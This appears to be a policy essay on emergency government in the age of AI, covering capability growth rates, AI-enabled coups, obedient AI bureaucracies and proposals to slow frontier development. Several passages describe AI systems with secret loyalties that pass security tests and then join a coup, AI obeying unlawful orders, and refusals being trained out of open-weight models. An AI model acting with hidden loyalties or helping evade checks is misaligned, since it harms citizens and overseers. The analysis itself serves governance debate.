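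If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This measure doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

The table applies that rate to some legal intervals. The last column uses a different measure from the same study. This measure, the quality of a model's final result regardless of how much chip time it used, doubles about every 14.6 months.

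| Interval | Example | Growth in efficiency | Growth in final results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | Provisional order under the FRONTIER Act | 1.4-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 90 days | Final order under the FRONTIER Act | 2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months | Parliament's reviews of the Coronavirus Act | 4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 year | Renewal of a US national emergency | 16-fold | 1.8-fold |

The sixteenfold figure is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, so growth over a year could be anywhere from about fivefold to more than a hundredfold. The fast trend is also less than a year old, and it shouldn't be extended over the three-year sunset suggested for the Kill Switch Act, where it would give a factor of 4,096.

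Research also requires more than choosing experiments efficiently. The eight problems came with quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems this could be chance. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a truly new component. Similarly, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

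The measure is an even weaker indicator of danger, which depends on what harm a model can do, how good its safeguards are and who can use it. A model that needs half as much chip time to solve a research problem has not become twice as good at breaking into a hospital's computers. Efficiency affects danger indirectly, because more efficient research should bring the next dangerous ability sooner.

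Emergency AI measures should probably expire sooner than traditional emergency measures. An emergency order depends on a factual finding, such as that a particular model can do things no other public model can, and that finding could be out of date within three months.

A legislature that has to renew an order every month will soon stop reading it. It might work better if an order lapsed on a fixed date or when a substantially more capable model appears, whichever comes first, unless officials test the current models and make a new finding. The law that grants the power can last longer. Congress could not rewrite that law every three months, but it would not need to if the criteria described dangerous abilities instead of particular models.

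### Officials who can refuse

The most serious objection to crisis government is that AI could carry out its orders. Past emergency rulers needed people, who sometimes refused or stalled, as many South Korean soldiers did in 2024. Refusal doesn't always work, though. A CDC doctor would not support the Title 42 order but could not stop it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy:

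- A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The people who build AI systems could give them secret loyalties. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and then take part in a coup.
- A small group could get sole access to the best AI for weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy, and use it to build up power until a coup became possible.

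Crisis government would make the first and third of these easier. An emergency gives officials a reason to skip the usual rules on staffing and buying software, and to keep a dangerous model to themselves. The White House's secret framework for approving early users of frontier models already restricts access mildly, to a fairly wide group of companies.

Rozenshtein is more concerned with a president's control over the ordinary bureaucracy. Before Eisenhower took office, Harry Truman predicted that he would give orders as he had in the army and "nothing will happen." One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees, and even a diligent president has time to form opinions on only 20 or 30 major issues.

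AI could remove that limit. Rozenshtein imagines a model, trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, that would check every memo against the president's likely wishes. It could supply a presidential opinion even on a wetlands permit the president has never heard of. He notes that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. Meta could not have refused, because anyone can download the model's weights.

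*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, written by a group of legal scholars for Lawfare, adds some less obvious effects. A human official who receives an illegal order has selfish reasons to refuse it, since the law protects employees who refuse and a later administration might prosecute those who obey. An AI system has neither reason, and it would not leak a scandal to a newspaper unless somebody had designed it to. It could also finish an operation before a judge had time to stop it, and if it hacked a rival politician, investigators might never prove that the government was responsible.

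### From "could" to "would"

All these writers describe what AI makes possible. Before a government actually used AI to escape its checks, five things would have to happen:

1. AI becomes able to do the work of the people who might refuse.
2. The government hands that work over to it.
3. The AI obeys unlawful orders.
4. A leader wants to give them.
5. Courts, rival politicians and voters fail to stop the leader in time.

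Rozenshtein says today's technology is enough for everything he describes. That is plausible for monitoring employees, and increasingly for replacing some who work at a computer. It is much less plausible for replacing soldiers and police officers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mostly writing about AI more capable than today's.

Governments also adopt new software slowly, as the legal scholars writing in Lawfare admit. An emergency would be a good excuse to hurry.

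AI models do not always obey, either. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to work on one of the eight problems in Jaffe and Sherburn's study. But a model's refusals depend on how its developer trained it, and a government can drop a developer that insists on restrictions, as the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. A government could also download a model with public weights and train the refusals out of it.

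Most governments that have declared emergencies haven't used them to entrench themselves, which is fairly reassuring about leaders' intentions. But those leaders all needed many willing helpers, so their behavior cannot show what leaders would do if they didn't need them.

If each of the five steps had an even chance and none affected the others, all five would happen about 3% of the time. But the steps do affect each other. A leader who wants more power will push for obedient AI, and an emergency makes such AI easier to get. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives a reason to expect the checks to fail together as well. It considers a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) with some authority to govern. The AI's accountability and people's ability to correct it would normally be separate protections, but both depend on humans understanding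 what it is doing, so both weaken at once if people lose that understanding. The argument is theoretical, but it applies fairly well to a president whose AI systems nobody outside the executive can inspect.

A sudden AI-enabled coup therefore still looks some way off. Gradual executive aggrandizement could happen with much less advanced AI, because it does not require robot soldiers. When Turkey's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, it removed their resistance but also lost their work. If AI could do much of that work, a future government could carry out a purge with much less disruption.

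### Narrow powers agreed in advance

A legislature could prepare for a fast crisis by deciding beforehand exactly what officials may do in one. For example, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post by annawang (2026), proposes requiring developers to test each new version of a frontier model for a fixed period before using it for their own work. The period would initially be ten days and might rise to 90. It would begin when the developer gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact weights.

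In an emergency, the auditor could let a developer use one named version of a model early to deal with one specific incident. For example, a model might already be doing damage, and the developer might have just trained another that could stop it. A standards body or the legislature would then have to confirm or revoke the permission within a set number of days. This exception could take effect within hours and would be very hard to turn into general authority.

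The same law could list what an emergency does not permit, as Britain's Civil Contingencies Act does. It could forbid the government from using the emergency to replace police officers, soldiers or election officials with AI systems. This ban would not slow an order to shut down a model, and it would protect the people whose ability to refuse orders matters most.

Some crises would fall outside any narrow list, and officials would then be tempted to stretch the law. Rozenshtein has a more basic doubt about limits on presidential power, because a president can veto them, interpret those that pass narrowly, or classify the AI systems they apply to. That is a good reason to pass such limits early, before a president comes to depend on the systems.

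### Checks that also work faster

Davidson prefers building AI into democratic institutions so that they can keep up. For instance, two governments negotiating an arms agreement could each explain their needs and limits to an AI system. The two systems would search thousands of possible deals and propose one within a day, and human leaders would decide whether to accept it.

The scholars in Lawfare suggest ways to help Congress and the courts keep up with the executive. Government AI systems could send congressional committees real-time reports on their own activities, report some abuses to Congress automatically, and comply with court orders without waiting for an official's instructions. Judges and legislators would need their own AI tools to understand what these systems are doing. Rozenshtein also proposes an inspector general for AI with technical staff and access to classified systems,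 though he worries that the agencies it inspects might come to control the office.

Faster tools would help most where a check is slow because people lack information. A judge could use them to search a million pages of government records in an afternoon. They would help much less where the delay is political. AI can draft a compromise in a minute, but a majority still has to vote for it. No software would have persuaded House leaders to allow votes on the tariff emergencies in 2025.

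A new danger is that one flaw or secret loyalty could mislead the White House, Congress and the courts at once if all three relied on the same company's model. Buying from different developers would reduce this risk.

### Slowing development so that ordinary government can keep up

If AI moves too fast for legislatures, another solution is to slow it down. Support for this grew quickly in 2026, including inside AI companies. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance more slowly so that efforts to prevent the risks can keep up.

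On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

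These steps probably have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay adds a median of only two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay adds so little time because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

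The waiting periods would have a larger effect, if companies kept to them throughout the intelligence explosion. The table combines Lifland's estimates with those in Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

| Delay to | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months* |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months* |
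| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days |

*For a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Four months would not have been enough for the D.C. Circuit to finish Anthropic's case against the Pentagon.

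But checks and balances depend on more than when superintelligence arrives. A 60-day wait would also give inspectors time to examine each major new model before it helped build the next one. A legislature or court would then at least be dealing with a model that someone independent had tested.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with Amodei's plan. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks it is far too weak. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it should stop. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. His objection is hard to answer while the slowdown is voluntary, because a company that sets its own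 pace can change its mind whenever a competitor catches up.

A compulsory slowdown would require giving the government broad power to inspect models inside companies and block their use. Lifland supports giving the government this power despite "many huge problems". A slowdown would still be safer than emergency rule if the law set one published waiting period for every company, because anyone could check whether officials were applying it fairly. But a law that exempted the government's own AI projects could leave officials with the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

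### Disagreements about facts and about values

Amodei and Lifland both want to slow down, but they disagree about how much time safety requires. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, while Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". This is largely a factual dispute about safety research and Chinese AI, and evidence could narrow it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it.

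China also complicates the case for a purely American slowdown, which Amodei fears would let authoritarian states get ahead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. That might reduce the problem, but it would not stop China's own research. Davidson would not pause yet, but he wants an agreement with China ready in advance because negotiating one during a crisis would take too long.

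Part of the disagreement is about values. Amodei gives a lot of weight to the harm a delay would cause, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Lifland's priority is to stop anyone from building AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know how to build it safely. People who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about how many deaths from delayed cures to accept for a safer transition.

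The argument over obedient bureaucracies is also mostly about values. Supporters of strong presidential control think officials should carry out the wishes of the president voters elected. Rozenshtein thinks officials' slowness and independence help to prevent tyranny. Both have a point, because a civil servant who can quietly obstruct an illegal order can also obstruct a lawful one that most voters wanted. An AI system that refused only unlawful orders would in theory satisfy both sides, but someone would have to decide which orders it treats as unlawful, and in an emergency that is often disputed.
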